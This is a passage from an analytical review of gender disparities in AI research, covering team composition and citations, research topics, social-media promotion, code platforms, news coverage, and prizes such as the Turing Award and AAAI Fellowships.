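In the largest study of mixed teams, *Gender-diverse teams produce more novel and higher-impact scientific ideas*, Yang, Tian and colleagues (2022) analysed 6.6 million medical papers from 2000 to 2019. For teams with more than six authors, 10.2% of papers by mixed teams were among the 5% most cited of their year, compared with 8.9% of papers by one-gender teams, a relative difference of 14.6%. Mixed teams had an advantage at every team size, and it grew as the split approached 50:50.

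They also measured novelty, by checking whether a paper's reference list combined journals that earlier papers had rarely cited together. Among large teams, 48% of papers by mixed-gender teams were novel by this measure, compared with 44% of papers by same-gender teams.

Yang and colleagues compared teams of equivalent size and adjusted for journal quality, institutional prestige, and the authors' earlier citations and career age. They also used individual fixed effects, which control for a researcher's constant traits by comparing the same person's papers with different teams. Mixed teams had a wider range of expertise, more outside collaborators and more international members. Adjusting for these differences shrank the mixed teams' advantage but did not remove it. Teams led by women and teams led by men both did better when they were mixed.

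In 15 of the 45 medical subfields, which accounted for 17% of the papers, more diverse teams had no citation advantage or did worse. Northwestern University's *gender balanced teams produce more innovative impactful scientific research* (2022) reported that the advantage also appeared on average in 18 other disciplines. The university attributed the advantage to gender balance "or an unknown factor" closely tied to it.

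Medicine has a larger share of women than machine learning, which could matter for this comparison. Women were about 42% of the medical authors, so a gender-balanced team is close to typical in medicine. In language processing, an evenly split team of eight would have more than twice the usual share of women, and may be unusual in other ways, such as its topic.

*The Effect of Gender Diversity on Scientific Team Impact*, partly by the same researchers as the language-processing study, used contribution statements from more than 130,000 papers, mostly biomedical, to divide each team into leaders and supporting members. In small teams, a mix of women and men among the leaders was associated with fewer citations over five years, while in large teams there was no clear association. A mix among the supporting members was associated with more citations in teams of any size. If the same holds in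 machine learning, a single gender percentage for a whole team would hide this difference between leaders and supporting members.

Most of the evidence on AI papers in general is about who works with whom. Hajibabaei, Schiffauerova and Ebadi (2021), in *Gender-Specific Patterns in the Artificial Intelligence Scientific Ecosystem*, collected 39,679 papers from 2000 to 2019 and found that a growing share of co-author pairs were mixed-gender. They interpreted this as a change in preferences, but the share of mixed pairs would rise with women's share of authors even if preferences stayed the same. Over the whole period, 36% of the two million pairs were mixed, compared with about 38% if people had paired up regardless of gender. Ding and colleagues found a clearer tendency for researchers to write with people of their own gender.

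Hajibabaei and colleagues found that researchers who link otherwise separate groups of co-authors were cited more, among both women and men. Women in these positions averaged 20.6 citations per paper and men 28.2, but the women also had shorter careers (4.9 years against 6.1). The study did not test whether mixed teams get more citations.

The closest evidence covers computer science as a whole and does not show an advantage for mixed teams. In the citation study by Nakajima and colleagues, papers with a woman in one lead position and a man in the other received almost the expected number of citations, or slightly fewer. Hongquan Shen and colleagues studied 1.3 million computer scientists in 2022 and found that working with more people of the other gender was associated with better performance for men and worse performance for women. A team's average performance could therefore improve even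 if mainly its men benefit.

### Shared information, friction and selection

Social psychologists have reasons to expect mixed-gender teams to do either better or worse than single-gender teams. According to one theory, people with different backgrounds know different things and question each other's assumptions, so a mixed team should make better decisions. According to another, people sort themselves and others into groups by visible traits such as gender and trust their own group more, so a mixed team should lose time to conflict and share less information.

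Zhang and colleagues combined these theories to explain their inverted U, proposing that people in a minority below 5% are ignored, those in a minority of 5% to 15% contribute new ideas, and a minority above 15% forms a rival camp. This account is hard to apply to real teams. In a team of seven, one woman is 14% of the team and two are 29%, so adding a second woman would have to turn cooperation into conflict. Zhang and colleagues did not measure conflict or cooperation. Kanter's own work also conflicts with their account, since she argued that women in a very small minority become "tokens", whom colleagues watch closely and tend to leave out.

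Experiments have not settled which theory is right. According to *Revisiting the Effects of Gender Diversity in Small Groups on Divergent Thinking*, studies of how gender diversity affects group creativity have found positive effects, negative effects and no effect. One proposed explanation is that gender divides a group only when something in the situation, such as a task people associate with men, draws attention to it.

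Specht and Crowston (2022), in *Interdisciplinary collaboration from diverse science teams can produce significant outcomes*, studied 22 scientific working groups. The more diverse groups produced more papers and citations, largely because they worked across more disciplines, but their members were less satisfied. Members of more gender-balanced groups, however, were more satisfied. The friction in these groups therefore seems to have come from other differences, such as discipline, although 22 groups is a small sample.

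Differences in how strong teams recruit may explain the pattern without either theory. A well-known laboratory gets more applications and can choose from more women. A researcher with many contacts can assemble a team that is both more expert and more mixed. Such teams would get more citations even if their gender mix had no effect. *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, a review of research on group performance, describes a study in which the link between gender mix and performance disappeared after researchers accounted for members' individual abilities.

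Individual fixed effects address only part of this objection, because they control for lasting differences between researchers but not for differences between one researcher's projects. If a professor brings in more people for her most promising idea, that project's team will tend to be larger and more mixed than her other teams.

Random assignment avoids the problem. In 2013, Sander Hoogendoorn, Hessel Oosterbeek and Mirjam van Praag published an experiment that randomly assigned business students in Amsterdam to teams with different shares of women. Each team ran a small company for a year, and teams with an equal mix had higher sales and profits than teams dominated by men. This is better evidence of cause than any citation study, but running a student company is very different from doing research. A similar trial could randomly assign students to project teams at a machine-learning summer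 school and have reviewers score the results without seeing the students' names.

### Topics with more and fewer women

Team studies usually adjust for topic, which hides any effect of gender on what people choose to study. *Gender Diversity in AI Research*, a 2019 report by Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos and Juan Mateos-Garcia for the British innovation foundation Nesta, was an early large study of gender and topic choice. They searched the abstracts of 1.37 million arXiv papers for about 2,250 AI-related terms and found 74,407 AI papers.

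Women were 13.8% of the AI authors and 15.5% of the other authors, but 25.4% of AI papers had at least one woman, compared with 21.0% of the rest, probably because AI papers had more authors. In 2018, about 40% of AI papers in astrophysics and 35% in biology had at least one woman, compared with roughly 25% in machine learning and robotics. These figures exaggerate the difference in women's share of authors because astrophysicists and biologists often work in large teams.

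At least one woman appeared on 30% of AI papers from the Netherlands, 16% from Singapore and 10% from Japan. The researchers left out China because the software could not infer gender from enough Chinese names. Among the institutions with the most papers, women were 11.3% of the AI authors at Google, 12.0% at Microsoft and 15.7% at IBM, and only the University of Washington had more than 25%. These figures predate most of the field's growth and are now mainly of historical interest.

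Stathoulopoulos and Mateos-Garcia also compared the wording of abstracts. Among British papers about technology and society from 2012 and 2015, the most distinctive terms in those with a woman author included "fairness", "health", "gender" and "personality". These papers are a small part of the data, and the difference may partly reflect team size.

Their citation results are harder to interpret. In the same subject area, papers with a higher share of women had more citations on average, with a correlation of 0.62. But they calculated this correlation from group averages, which hide most of the variation between papers, and left out papers with fewer than seven citations. They also tested many combinations of country and subject. Some of the significant correlations were positive and others negative, such as −0.7 for British papers on optimisation. In most single years they found no significant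 relationship.

Newer evidence shows a larger difference in AI ethics and fairness. For *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'*, Joshua Tint searched the archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics for 15 topics and looked up the 50 highest-ranked researchers for each. He determined their gender from biographies and the pronouns in them, not from first names. Women were 34% of the 150 researchers on bias, fairness and ethics, and 18% of the 600 on other topics, such as machine translation and speech recognition.

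A 16-point gap is too large to be chance in a sample of this size. However, who counted as a leading researcher depended on the search engine's ranking. No one appeared under more than one topic, which is surprising for subjects as close as language models and word embeddings. This suggests that the ranking was a rough guide. The figures also describe only prominent researchers, and students may be distributed differently.

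Women's share of first authors also varies with the type of conference. Mohammad found that women were first authors of 33% to 36% of the papers at three language-processing conferences outside the top tier, including LREC, the main one for datasets and other language resources. At EMNLP, a top-tier conference and one of the three that Zhang and colleagues studied, the share was 21% to 24%. Women's work in this field may therefore be concentrated in less prestigious areas as well as in particular subjects.

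### Interest, opportunity and assigned work

Differences in interests probably explain part of the pattern. Women are on average more interested in people, and research on fairness or health involves people more directly than research on optimisation. People may also study problems that affect them. Joy Buolamwini began testing face-analysis software after a program failed to detect her own face. In 2018 she and Timnit Gebru reported that commercial systems misjudged the gender of up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

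Differences in opportunity can produce the same pattern even if women and men have the same interests. Tint suggested that women may find fairness research more welcoming and that students follow role models, so a topic with many women attracts more of them. He also argued that professors may favour students like themselves, which would keep women's share low in other topics. His data cover a single point in time, so they cannot show whether the field was welcoming before many women joined it or became so afterwards.

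University of Manchester's *The AI Thesis Network* (2025) found that men supervised 73.4% of British doctoral theses related to AI, and suggested that this might also influence students' topics. But it did not compare the topics of students supervised by men with those of students supervised by women. Women's 26.6% share of supervision is close to their share of the field, which is about a quarter.

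The evidence for assigned work mostly concerns tasks within a team. *The Effect of Gender Diversity on Scientific Team Impact* cites a study by Vincent Larivière and colleagues in which men more often did the conceptual work and women the experiments. A 2017 experiment by Linda Babcock and colleagues suggests how such a division might arise. Each small group needed someone to volunteer for a task that benefited everyone but cost the volunteer. Women volunteered about 50% more often than men in mixed groups, but equally often in single-gender groups. This suggests that people in mixed groups expected women to volunteer, rather than that women liked the task more.

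It matters which explanation is right because topics differ in status. Nesta's *How gender diverse is the workforce of AI research?* noted that many researchers rank theoretical work above applied work, and proposed surveying women about how freely they had chosen their subjects. Researchers could survey new doctoral students about what they want to study and compare the answers with their first papers. If women and men start with similar interests but end up with different topics, the cause is something that happens during the doctorate.

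Some people hope that having more women in machine learning would change what the field works on. Evidence from medicine suggests that inventors' gender can matter. Rembrand Koning, Sampsa Samila and John-Paul Ferguson reported in 2021 that American biomedical patents by teams of women were 35% more likely than those by teams of men to concern women's health.

In language processing, however, having more women in the field would probably change the overall research agenda only modestly. If 10% of researchers work on fairness and ethics, and women are 34% of them and 18% of everyone else, then women are about twice as likely as men to work on these topics. If women's share of the whole field doubled to 39% and everyone kept the same preferences, the share of researchers working on fairness and ethics would rise from 10% to about 12%. A large change in priorities would have to come mainly from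 funding, from what conferences reward, or from men choosing different topics.

The concentration of women in fairness research could also limit their influence elsewhere. The people who build translation systems and speech datasets decide which languages are covered and whose voices are included. Tint therefore recommended that the Association for Computational Linguistics publish women's share by topic, because the field-wide average can rise while women's share of the teams building the main systems barely changes.

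## Attention on social media, code platforms and in the news

Leading machine-learning conferences accept thousands of papers a year, and many researchers learn about new work from social media. If the people who share papers there preferred those by men, fewer readers would come across women's papers, which could help explain why women's papers get fewer citations.

### Two accounts that share new papers

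In *Position*, Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024) looked for accounts on X (formerly Twitter) that regularly post other people's new preprints to a large audience. Only two accounts, those of AK and Aran Komatsuzaki, met their criteria. The two accounts posted half of the papers within 24 hours of their reaching arXiv, and 95% within a week.

To find out whether sharing raises citations, the researchers paired each shared paper with a similar one that the accounts had not shared. Both papers had to come from the same conference or journal in the same year. They also had to be in the same range for number of authors, and for the citations and h-index of their first author and most prominent author. (A researcher with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each.) Among the papers that met these conditions, software looked for the one whose title and abstract were closest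 in meaning to those of the shared paper.

| | AK | Aran Komatsuzaki |
|---|---|---|
| Papers shared, December 2018 to October 2023 | 9,171 | 1,273 |
| Shared papers with a match | 6,890 | 955 |
| Median citations, shared papers | 24 | 31 |
| Median citations, matched papers | 14 | 12 |
| Men among first authors of identified gender | 80% | 81% |

The accounts shared papers too early for citations to have influenced their choices. They could still have picked better papers, so Weissburg and colleagues compared review scores. Both papers had scores in 939 of the 7,222 distinct pairs, and the difference between shared and matched papers was small enough to be due to chance. This suggests that the accounts did not favour better papers, but the check covers only 13% of the pairs.

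They also used the scores to adjust their estimate. They assumed that sharing a paper does not change its review score, so any lead in scores must come from some hidden advantage, such as quality. They then subtracted that lead from the lead in citations:

$$(Y_1 - N_1) - (Y_0 - N_0),$$

where $Y_1$ is the percentage of shared papers in the top half by citations and $N_1$ the percentage in the top half by review score. $Y_0$ and $N_0$ are the same percentages for matched papers. Suppose that 60% of shared papers and 41% of matched papers were in the top half by citations, and 52% and 48% by review score. The lead in citations would be 19 percentage points, but the adjusted effect would be (60 − 52) − (41 − 48), or 15 points.

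In the real data, shared papers had an unadjusted lead over matched ones of 19 points for reaching the top half by citations, 16 for the top quarter and 9 for the top tenth. The adjustment reduced all three leads, but they remained clearly above zero. In relative terms, sharing matters more for the most-cited papers, although Weissburg and colleagues concluded that it matters less. If the two groups are the same size, a 9-point lead means that about 14.5% of shared papers reached the top tenth, against 5.5% of matched ones. The ratio is 2.6, compared with about 1.5 for the top half.

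The adjustment works only if hidden advantages raise citations and review scores equally. A paper that comes with a popular tool might gain many citations but score only slightly higher in review, so the estimates are probably still too high. Randomised experiments avoid this problem, but they have been too small to settle the question. *Social media promotion improves job market outcomes* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a biology experiment in which papers that science communicators promoted got 12% more citations over three years, a difference that could have been due to chance. Sharing by a large account very likely raises a paper's citations, but probably by less than the gap between the medians.

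### Whether the accounts favour men

Women were 20% of the first authors whose papers AK shared and 19% of those whose papers Komatsuzaki shared. Weissburg and colleagues compared these figures with the proportion of women among people who had recently earned computing doctorates in the United States, which was 23%. By this standard, women were slightly underrepresented on both accounts.

However, the accounts choose among new papers, not among everyone with a computing doctorate. Women were 21% of ICLR first authors in 2024, almost the same as their share on the accounts. Their share of first authors was 11% in 2017, and if it rose steadily, it averaged about 17% from 2019 to 2023, when the accounts posted nearly all of these papers. Compared with that average, women were slightly overrepresented on the accounts.

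Neither comparison is exact. The accounts mostly shared papers with American affiliations, and women make up a larger share of AI authors in the United States than in most other countries, so their expected share may be somewhat above the worldwide ICLR figure. Weissburg and colleagues also labelled gender with a service that combines names with face recognition on photos found online, while the ICLR figures are based on first names alone.

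The best comparison group would be the matched papers, which resemble the shared ones in topic, venue and author prominence, but Weissburg and colleagues gave no gender figures for them. They also did not report whether sharing raised citations as much for women's papers as for men's.

The five most frequent authors on each account are all men. Two appear on both lists, so there are eight in total. AK posted 85 papers by one of them, the robotics researcher Sergey Levine. But if women were 18% of senior authors, as at ICLR, eight senior authors picked at random would all be men about one time in five. The study gives good evidence that attention raises citations, but it gives none that these accounts favour men.

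### Men and women promoting their own work

The difference between men and women is clearer when authors post about their own papers. Hao Peng, Misha Teplitskiy and two colleagues examined 23 million tweets about 2.8 million papers by 3.5 million scientists, according to the University of Michigan's *Fewer women amplify their scientific voices online* (2025). Women were about 28% less likely than men to promote their own papers, after accounting for differences in field, institution and use of social media.

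The gap persisted in fields with similar numbers of men and women. It was widest among productive women at top-ranked institutions who published in high-impact journals, so a lack of confidence in weak work is unlikely to explain it.

Women in Academia Report's *Women Scientists Are Less Likely to Promote Their Research Online* covers tweets from 2013 to 2018. Women promoted their papers less than men did. Papers promoted by their authors got more tweets in total, but the increase was slightly smaller for women.

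One possible reason is backlash. *Scientific publications that use promotional language in the abstract receive more citations* cites studies in which people reacted badly to women who promoted themselves, because self-promotion conflicted with what they expected of women. Women who anticipate this reaction may reasonably decide to post less. The slightly smaller return fits this explanation, but it would also fit a simpler one, that women have fewer followers.

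If promotion raised a paper's citations by 12%, as in the biology experiment, and men promoted all their papers and women 72% of theirs, women's papers would get about 3% fewer citations on average. Men do not promote every paper, so the real effect would be smaller and could explain only a small part of the 6.3% citation shortfall for women-led papers in computer science. Self-promotion may matter more in other ways, for instance if an author's post leads a large account to share the paper.

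*Using social media to promote academic research*, an earlier study of journals in fields such as political science and communication, found that articles with more women authors were not shared less often on Twitter. Articles by men writing alone were shared least. Tweets also had the same relationship with later citations whatever the authors' gender. These results are compatible with those of Peng and his colleagues, who measured how often authors promoted their own articles, not how often anyone shared them.

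### An experiment with promotion by others

Qiu and colleagues tested the effect of promotion by established researchers. In the 2022–23 hiring season, 519 economists looking for jobs each wrote a tweet about their main paper. The team posted all the tweets from one account, then asked prominent economists in the same subfields to repost a randomly chosen group of them with a comment, which they did in 88% of cases.

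Tweets in the control group got about 900 views on average, and those in the promoted group got about 4,000 more. Candidates in the control group received an average of 5.4 invitations to visit an employer, and promoted candidates received one more. Women in the control group averaged three job offers, and women in the promoted group received 0.9 more (p = 0.024). Promotion did not significantly change the number of offers other candidates received.

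The result for women is promising but uncertain. Women were 30% of the participants, or about 154 people, and a fifth of all participants did not answer the final survey. Qiu and colleagues looked at women separately after finding no significant difference in benefit between underrepresented groups as a whole and everyone else. When researchers examine several subgroups, one of them can easily reach statistical significance by chance. A significant result for women and a non-significant one for the rest also does not prove that women benefited more.

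Tweets by candidates from underrepresented groups, most of whom were women, got about as many views and likes as those by other candidates. All the tweets were posted from the same account, so they reached the same followers. This suggests that women get less attention on social media because they have smaller networks and post less, rather than because readers overlook their work.

The promoter's standing in the field also mattered more than the size of the audience. Candidates whose papers were given to highly cited economists to promote received 2.1 more invitations than those whose papers were given to less-cited ones. Promoters with fewer followers brought better results than those with many, perhaps because they posted less often and their followers paid more attention. If the same is true in machine learning, a post by a senior researcher could help a student's career more than one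 by an account that shares thousands of papers. But the result may not carry over, because most machine-learning students do not find jobs through a yearly market as economics students do.

### Models on Hugging Face

Machine-learning professionals also gain recognition by publishing models and code. Hugging Face is a website where anyone can publish a trained model for others to download. Companies, universities and informal groups have pages there, which the site calls organisations.

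In *Exploring the Role of Women in Hugging Face Organizations*, Tubella Salinas, González and Martínez-Fernández (2025) found 192 organisations behind the 1,000 most downloaded models, with 14,988 members in total. They used the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro to infer each member's gender from their name and, where available, their location.

Women were 12% of all members and 17% of those whom the model could classify. The model left 30% of members unclassified, so women's true share could be anywhere from 12% to 42% even if every label were correct. The researchers also looked up 360 users by hand. The model's labels agreed only moderately with theirs, and they concluded that it could not reliably replace human judgement.

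No organisation had a majority of women, and 88 of the 192 had no women. The few with equal numbers of men and women had four members or fewer.

The researchers then compared downloads of each organisation's most downloaded model with the organisation's share of women. The correlation was practically zero (−0.03, p = 0.7).

The test could easily have missed a real relationship. The sample contains only organisations that already had a very popular model, which leaves out any that struggled to attract attention. The members of an organisation are also often not the people who made its model. For example, women had worked on google-bert's model, although none of the organisation's members were classified as women. Some other organisations had women as members, but none had worked on the model.

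Women's share of commits, which are saved changes to a project's files, was much lower than their share of members. Men made 83.4% of the 5,274 commits to the 192 models and women made 4.3%, while the rest came from automated accounts and people of unknown gender. Among people of known gender, women made about 5% of the commits.

This does not necessarily mean that women who build models contribute less than men who do. An organisation's members can include managers and others who never upload files, and a few very active people can account for a large share of the commits. The number of commits is also a poor measure of the value of the work, as Tubella Salinas and colleagues acknowledge. One commit might correct a spelling mistake and another might add the finished model.

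They also looked up the 100 most popular individual contributors by hand. Nine were women, 60 were men and 31 could not be identified, so women were 13% of those with a known gender. That is similar to the share of women in the organisations, and the small difference could be due to chance.

### Popularity and code quality on GitHub

GitHub is the main website where programmers share and work on code. Cynthia and Roy (2025), in *An Empirical Study on the Impact of Gender Diversity on Code Quality*, compared 39 AI projects there that had both men and women among their contributors with 156 that had only one gender. All the projects accompanied papers at leading AI conferences and had two to six contributors.

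They inferred gender with software that uses names and locations, and found seven errors when they checked 500 of its labels by hand. Women were about 10% of the 1,941 contributors they classified before the final selection.

Mixed projects were more popular, with a median of 42 forks (copies other users make to modify the code) compared with 22 for the rest. They were also larger, with a median of 26 code files compared with 16. Ten of the 16 features that Cynthia and Roy tested differed significantly, although most of the differences were small.

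The number of contributors may explain much of this, as team size may for co-authored papers. If women are 10% of contributors, a random pair has a 19% chance of including at least one woman and a team of six has a 47% chance, so mixed projects probably had more people to write code and attract users. Limiting both groups to projects with two to six contributors does not remove this difference in size. Popularity could also lead to mixed teams, because a well-known project attracts more volunteers, some of them women.

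Cynthia and Roy then scanned the code with SonarQube, a program that looks for signs of poor quality. These include "code smells", which are patterns that work but make the code harder to maintain, and high cyclomatic complexity, a count of the separate paths a program can take. Mixed projects generally had fewer code smells and lower complexity, but more places where SonarQube recommended a security check. The researchers did not test these differences for statistical significance because the groups were too small. This part of the study had only 36 mixed projects, including five medium-sized and eight large ones.

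They also compared files written only by women with files written only by men within mixed projects, and concluded that women's code was generally better. The evidence is weaker than it sounds because they reported total numbers of problems rather than rates, and longer files have more problems whoever writes them. The table divides the code smells by complexity, which tends to grow with the amount of code.

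| Files in mixed projects | Code smells | Cyclomatic complexity | Code smells per 100 units of complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small projects, by men | 533 | 1,842 | 29 |
| Small projects, by women | 308 | 2,548 | 12 |
| Large projects, by men | 2,053 | 9,221 | 22 |
| Large projects, by women | 633 | 2,401 | 26 |

By this rough measure, women's files had fewer problems than men's in small projects and slightly more in large ones. Files could also be compared by problems per file, but the article's figures conflict. Cynthia and Roy reported that women alone wrote 16% of the files in large projects, but their counts (169 of 417) give 41%. In files men and women wrote together, women's parts had fewer code smells and lower complexity, but women also wrote fewer lines.

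None of this shows whether other programmers judge women's code fairly. Josh Terrell and colleagues came closer to testing that in an earlier study of GitHub, which Cynthia and Roy cite. It examined pull requests, which are changes programmers propose to a project, for software in general. Project owners accepted women's proposals more often than men's when the programmer's gender was not visible, and less often when it was. This is consistent with bias against women, although programmers who reveal their gender may differ in other ways from those who do not.

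### People named in news about AI

*Are Women Being Left Out of AI?* (2026), from Harvard's media research centre, the Shorenstein Center, includes an analysis of more than 78,000 American news articles about AI. Headlines named men 14.6 times as often as women, and articles cited men as experts 4.3 times as often, so women received about 6% of the headline mentions and 19% of the expert citations.

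The figure for experts is close to what would be expected from the make-up of the field. At ICLR in 2024 there were 4.6 men for every woman among last authors and 3.8 among first authors. *Four biases that leave under-represented groups out of GenAI-assisted journalism* reports a similar ratio, about four men to one woman, in a separate count of AI news that included contributors and people featured in the stories as well as experts.

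Other comparison groups would lead to a less favourable conclusion. Women hold 27% of AI roles at AI companies. Journalists also often write about bias and ethics, and women are about a third of the leading language-processing researchers on those subjects. If reporters chose experts in proportion to who studies the topics they cover, women's share of those experts might be well above 19%.

The make-up of AI leadership explains only part of the gender gap in headlines. Women hold 13% of top executive posts at AI companies. If headlines named executives in proportion to their numbers, men would appear 6.7 times as often as women, less than half the ratio the Shorenstein Center found. Headlines about AI also name politicians, investors and researchers, and each of these groups has its own gender balance.

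News coverage is also spread unevenly among executives. The best-known people in the industry, such as Elon Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI, are men, and a count of mentions includes every appearance. Suppose there are 100 executives, 13 of them women, and the ten most famous get 70% of the mentions. If all ten are men and the other 90 executives share the rest equally, women get about 4% of the mentions, or one for every 22 that go to men. If one of the ten is a woman who gets as much attention as each of the other nine, the ratio falls to about eight to one. The observed ratio of 14.6 lies between these two, so the concentration of coverage on a few famous people could produce it even if journalists treated equally prominent men and women the same.

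Attention was similarly concentrated in an earlier study of academics. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* counted news mentions, up to September 2019, of the 150 most-cited AI academics in each of the United States and the United Kingdom. The ten most-mentioned people in each country received at least 70% of that country's mentions. Journalists interviewed for the study said they often returned to sources who gave usable quotes quickly, and some reused quotes from other articles. Both habits favour people who are already well known.

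Women were 6% of the 300 academics and received 6.7% of the news mentions, roughly in proportion to their numbers, but the two countries differed sharply. In the United States, eight women received 11.4% of the mentions, about twice their share of the academics. In the United Kingdom, ten women received 1.4%, about a fifth of their share. With so few women in each group, one or two frequently quoted people could account for most of that difference.

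## Prizes, invited talks and fellowships

A handful of committee members decide who wins a prize, whereas reviews, citations and posts come from thousands of people. Two professional bodies give the field's best-known honours. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) gives the $1 million Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, and elects ACM Fellows every year. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) elects a smaller group of AAAI Fellows for contributions to AI.

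| Honour | Years | People honoured | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing Award | 1966–2025 | 81 | 3 (4%) |
| AAAI Fellows | 2016–2026 | 109 | 33 (30%) |
| ACM Fellows | 2025 | 71 | 13 (18%) |

The Turing figure combines the 77 winners up to 2023 listed in MacTutor's *Turing Award* with the four men who have won since. The women are Frances Allen (2006, compilers), Barbara Liskov (2008, programming languages) and Shafi Goldwasser (2012, cryptography). Twelve people have won mainly for AI, from Marvin Minsky in 1969 to Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton in 2024, and all were men.

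Women's share of newly elected AAAI fellows ranged from none of the seven in 2017 to five of the ten in 2022. AAAI's list does not give genders, so these counts are based on the fellows' names. Wilde names the women in the 2025 class of ACM Fellows in *Congratulations to 2025 ACM Fellows*.

### From nomination to decision

Candidates for the Turing Award must be nominated. *What Kind of Person Wins the Turing Award?* (Shangguan, Zheng and Luo, 2021) explains that prominent people write letters of support, which must give evidence of the candidate's lasting influence. An opinion article in IEEE Spectrum, *Turing Award for Computer Scientists*, argued that this makes a candidate's network important. A woman with fewer senior contacts could therefore miss out even if the committee judged every nomination fairly.

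The committee also depends heavily on what nominators choose to tell it. When critics objected on diversity grounds to one of the winners for 2020, ACM said in its *Response to the Open Letter from CSForInclusion* that the nomination package had raised no concerns. ACM's *Guidelines on Conflict of Interest* (2024) now bar its officers and executives from nominating or endorsing candidates.

ACM's *Awards Committee* lists 20 people who served on the Turing Award committee between 2006 and 2025, seven of them women, including Liskov. Having women on the committee does not rule out bias against women, since the women professors in Moss-Racusin's hiring experiment favoured the male applicant as much as the men did.

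AAAI has more detailed rules for choosing its fellows. According to AAAI (2026), a candidate must have been a member for the past three years and has usually worked for at least ten years since the doctorate. One person nominates the candidate, two others write references, and one of the three must already be a fellow. Nine fellows then choose among the candidates, and three of the nine are replaced each year. Gender could matter most at the nomination stage, because most existing fellows are men and researchers tend to work with people of their own gender. AAAI reduces this risk by giving most weight to references from people who have not supervised, written with or worked alongside the candidate.

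Neither body publishes the names of unsuccessful nominees, so outsiders cannot tell whether a shortage of women begins with the nominators or the committee.

### How many women should have won the Turing Award

Women are about a quarter of new doctoral graduates in computing today, but most Turing winners finished their education decades ago. If winners take their doctorate about 25 years before the award, the fair comparison is with women's share of graduates at that time. The expected number of women is

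$$E = \sum_t N_t\, w_{t-25},$$

where $N_t$ is the number of winners in year $t$ and $w_{t-25}$ is women's share of computing doctorates 25 years earlier. The US National Center for Education Statistics, in figures from NCES (2022), counts those doctorates by sex. In 2000, women earned 131 of 779, or 16.8%. Two people won the 2025 award, so that year adds 2 × 0.168 = 0.34 to the expected number. The single award of 1996 adds only 0.02, because women earned 3 of the 128 doctorates in 1971.

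If each of the 45 winners from 1996 to 2025 had been drawn at random from the graduates of 25 years earlier, the expected number of women would be 5.5, compared with the three who won. Random draws would produce three or fewer women about 18% of the time, so chance could easily explain the shortfall.

The lag between doctorate and award matters a great deal. *Turing Award elites revisited* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) found that the median winner waited 28 years after their first publication, but that recent winners waited about 40. Liskov, for example, won 40 years after her 1968 doctorate, according to Stanford Magazine's *if you love what computers can do thank these folks*. The table therefore also shows the calculation with a 40-year lag for awards since 2011, which correspond to doctorates since 1971.

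| Awards | Lag | Winners | Women expected | Women who won | Probability of so few |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2025 | 25 years | 45 | 5.5 | 3 | 18% |
| 2011–2025 | 25 years | 24 | 3.7 | 1 | 10% |
| 2011–2025 | 40 years | 24 | 2.1 | 1 | 36% |
| 2013–2025 | 25 years | 21 | 3.2 | 0 | 3% |
| 2013–2025 | 40 years | 21 | 2.0 | 0 | 13% |

The run of 21 men since 2013 looks suspicious with the shorter lag but is not especially surprising with the longer one. Counting from just after the last woman won also makes any gap look more unusual than it is.

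Doctorates are also an imperfect comparison group. About one winner in six had no doctorate, 44 of the first 72 had a degree in mathematics, and many studied outside the United States. The early records are incomplete too. NCES data include no women among the 36 people who earned computing doctorates in 1967–68, the year Liskov finished hers.

Comparing the winners with professors instead of graduates would reverse the conclusion. Jin and colleagues cite an estimate that women held only 2.7% of tenured computer science posts in 1990. If women's share of eligible people had stayed at that level, we would expect 1.2 of the 45 winners since 1996 to be women, fewer than the three who won. But that comparison would hide any unfairness in how universities filled those posts.

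The sample of 45 winners, three of them women, is too small to show whether committees chose women less often than their share of doctorates would predict. It is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a tenth of the expected rate to one and a half times that rate.

### Fellows compared with their generation

The same calculation gives a different result for AAAI Fellows. With a lag of 20 years, it predicts about 21 women among the 109 fellows elected since 2016, but there were 33. An excess that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. A lag of 15 years raises the expected number only to about 23, because women's share of doctorates changed little in the 2000s.

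This might mean that the selection committee favours women, or that women who stay in AI research for 20 years have unusually strong records. AAAI also rewards service to the profession, and many of its fellows specialise in language or human–robot interaction, areas that may have more women than AI as a whole. We can't tell from the list of names which of these explanations are right, but the list makes it unlikely that requiring an existing fellow's support keeps many women out.

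Assuming a lag of 20 to 25 years, 12 to 16 women would be expected in the 2025 class of ACM Fellows, and there were 13. This is only one year's class, and it covers all of computing.

### Best papers and invited talks

NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR publish the names of their best-paper winners and invited speakers, but nobody appears to have published a count by gender. The nearest evidence is from the Brazilian conference BRACIS, where women were slightly underrepresented on the short list of best-paper nominees, though the gap could easily be due to chance.

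Conferences choose best papers from those they have already accepted. Reviewers or area chairs usually suggest candidates, and a small committee picks the winners. Review scores influence which papers reach the shortlist, so a small difference in scores matters more for these awards than for acceptance. If scores followed a bell curve and women's papers scored 0.1 standard deviations lower on average, 24% of women's papers would pass a threshold that 27% of men's papers pass, so women's papers would pass about one-eighth less often. If only 1% of men's papers passed the threshold, women's papers would pass about a quarter less often. The committee may also know who wrote the papers, because many are already online as preprints.

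Organisers choose invited speakers without anonymous review, and usually without applications, so reputation and personal contacts have more influence than in paper awards. Organisers can also deliberately balance the speakers by gender, which is hard to do with papers.

Whether women seem underrepresented among a conference's invited speakers can depend on the comparison group. Tran and colleagues reported that women were 22.6% of computer science faculty in the United States but 9.7% of last (usually senior) authors at ICLR 2020. A list of ten invited speakers would need about two women to match the faculty share and about one to match the last-author share.

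Counting winners for a few years would not show whether best-paper committees are biased. If women are 20% of eligible first authors and a conference gives five awards a year, no woman would win in about one year in three, even with an unbiased committee. A researcher would need roughly 80 awards to have a good chance of detecting a committee that chose women half as often as it should. Collecting that many would take 16 years at one conference, or between five and six years across three similar conferences.

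### Nobel Prizes and the stage before nomination

Researchers have studied the Nobel Prizes more thoroughly, partly because the record is longer. *Women and the Nobel Prize in the sciences* (Lunnemann and Jauffred, 2026) counted 30 women among 769 laureates in physics, chemistry, medicine and economics since 1901. All eight of the 2026 laureates in these fields were men.

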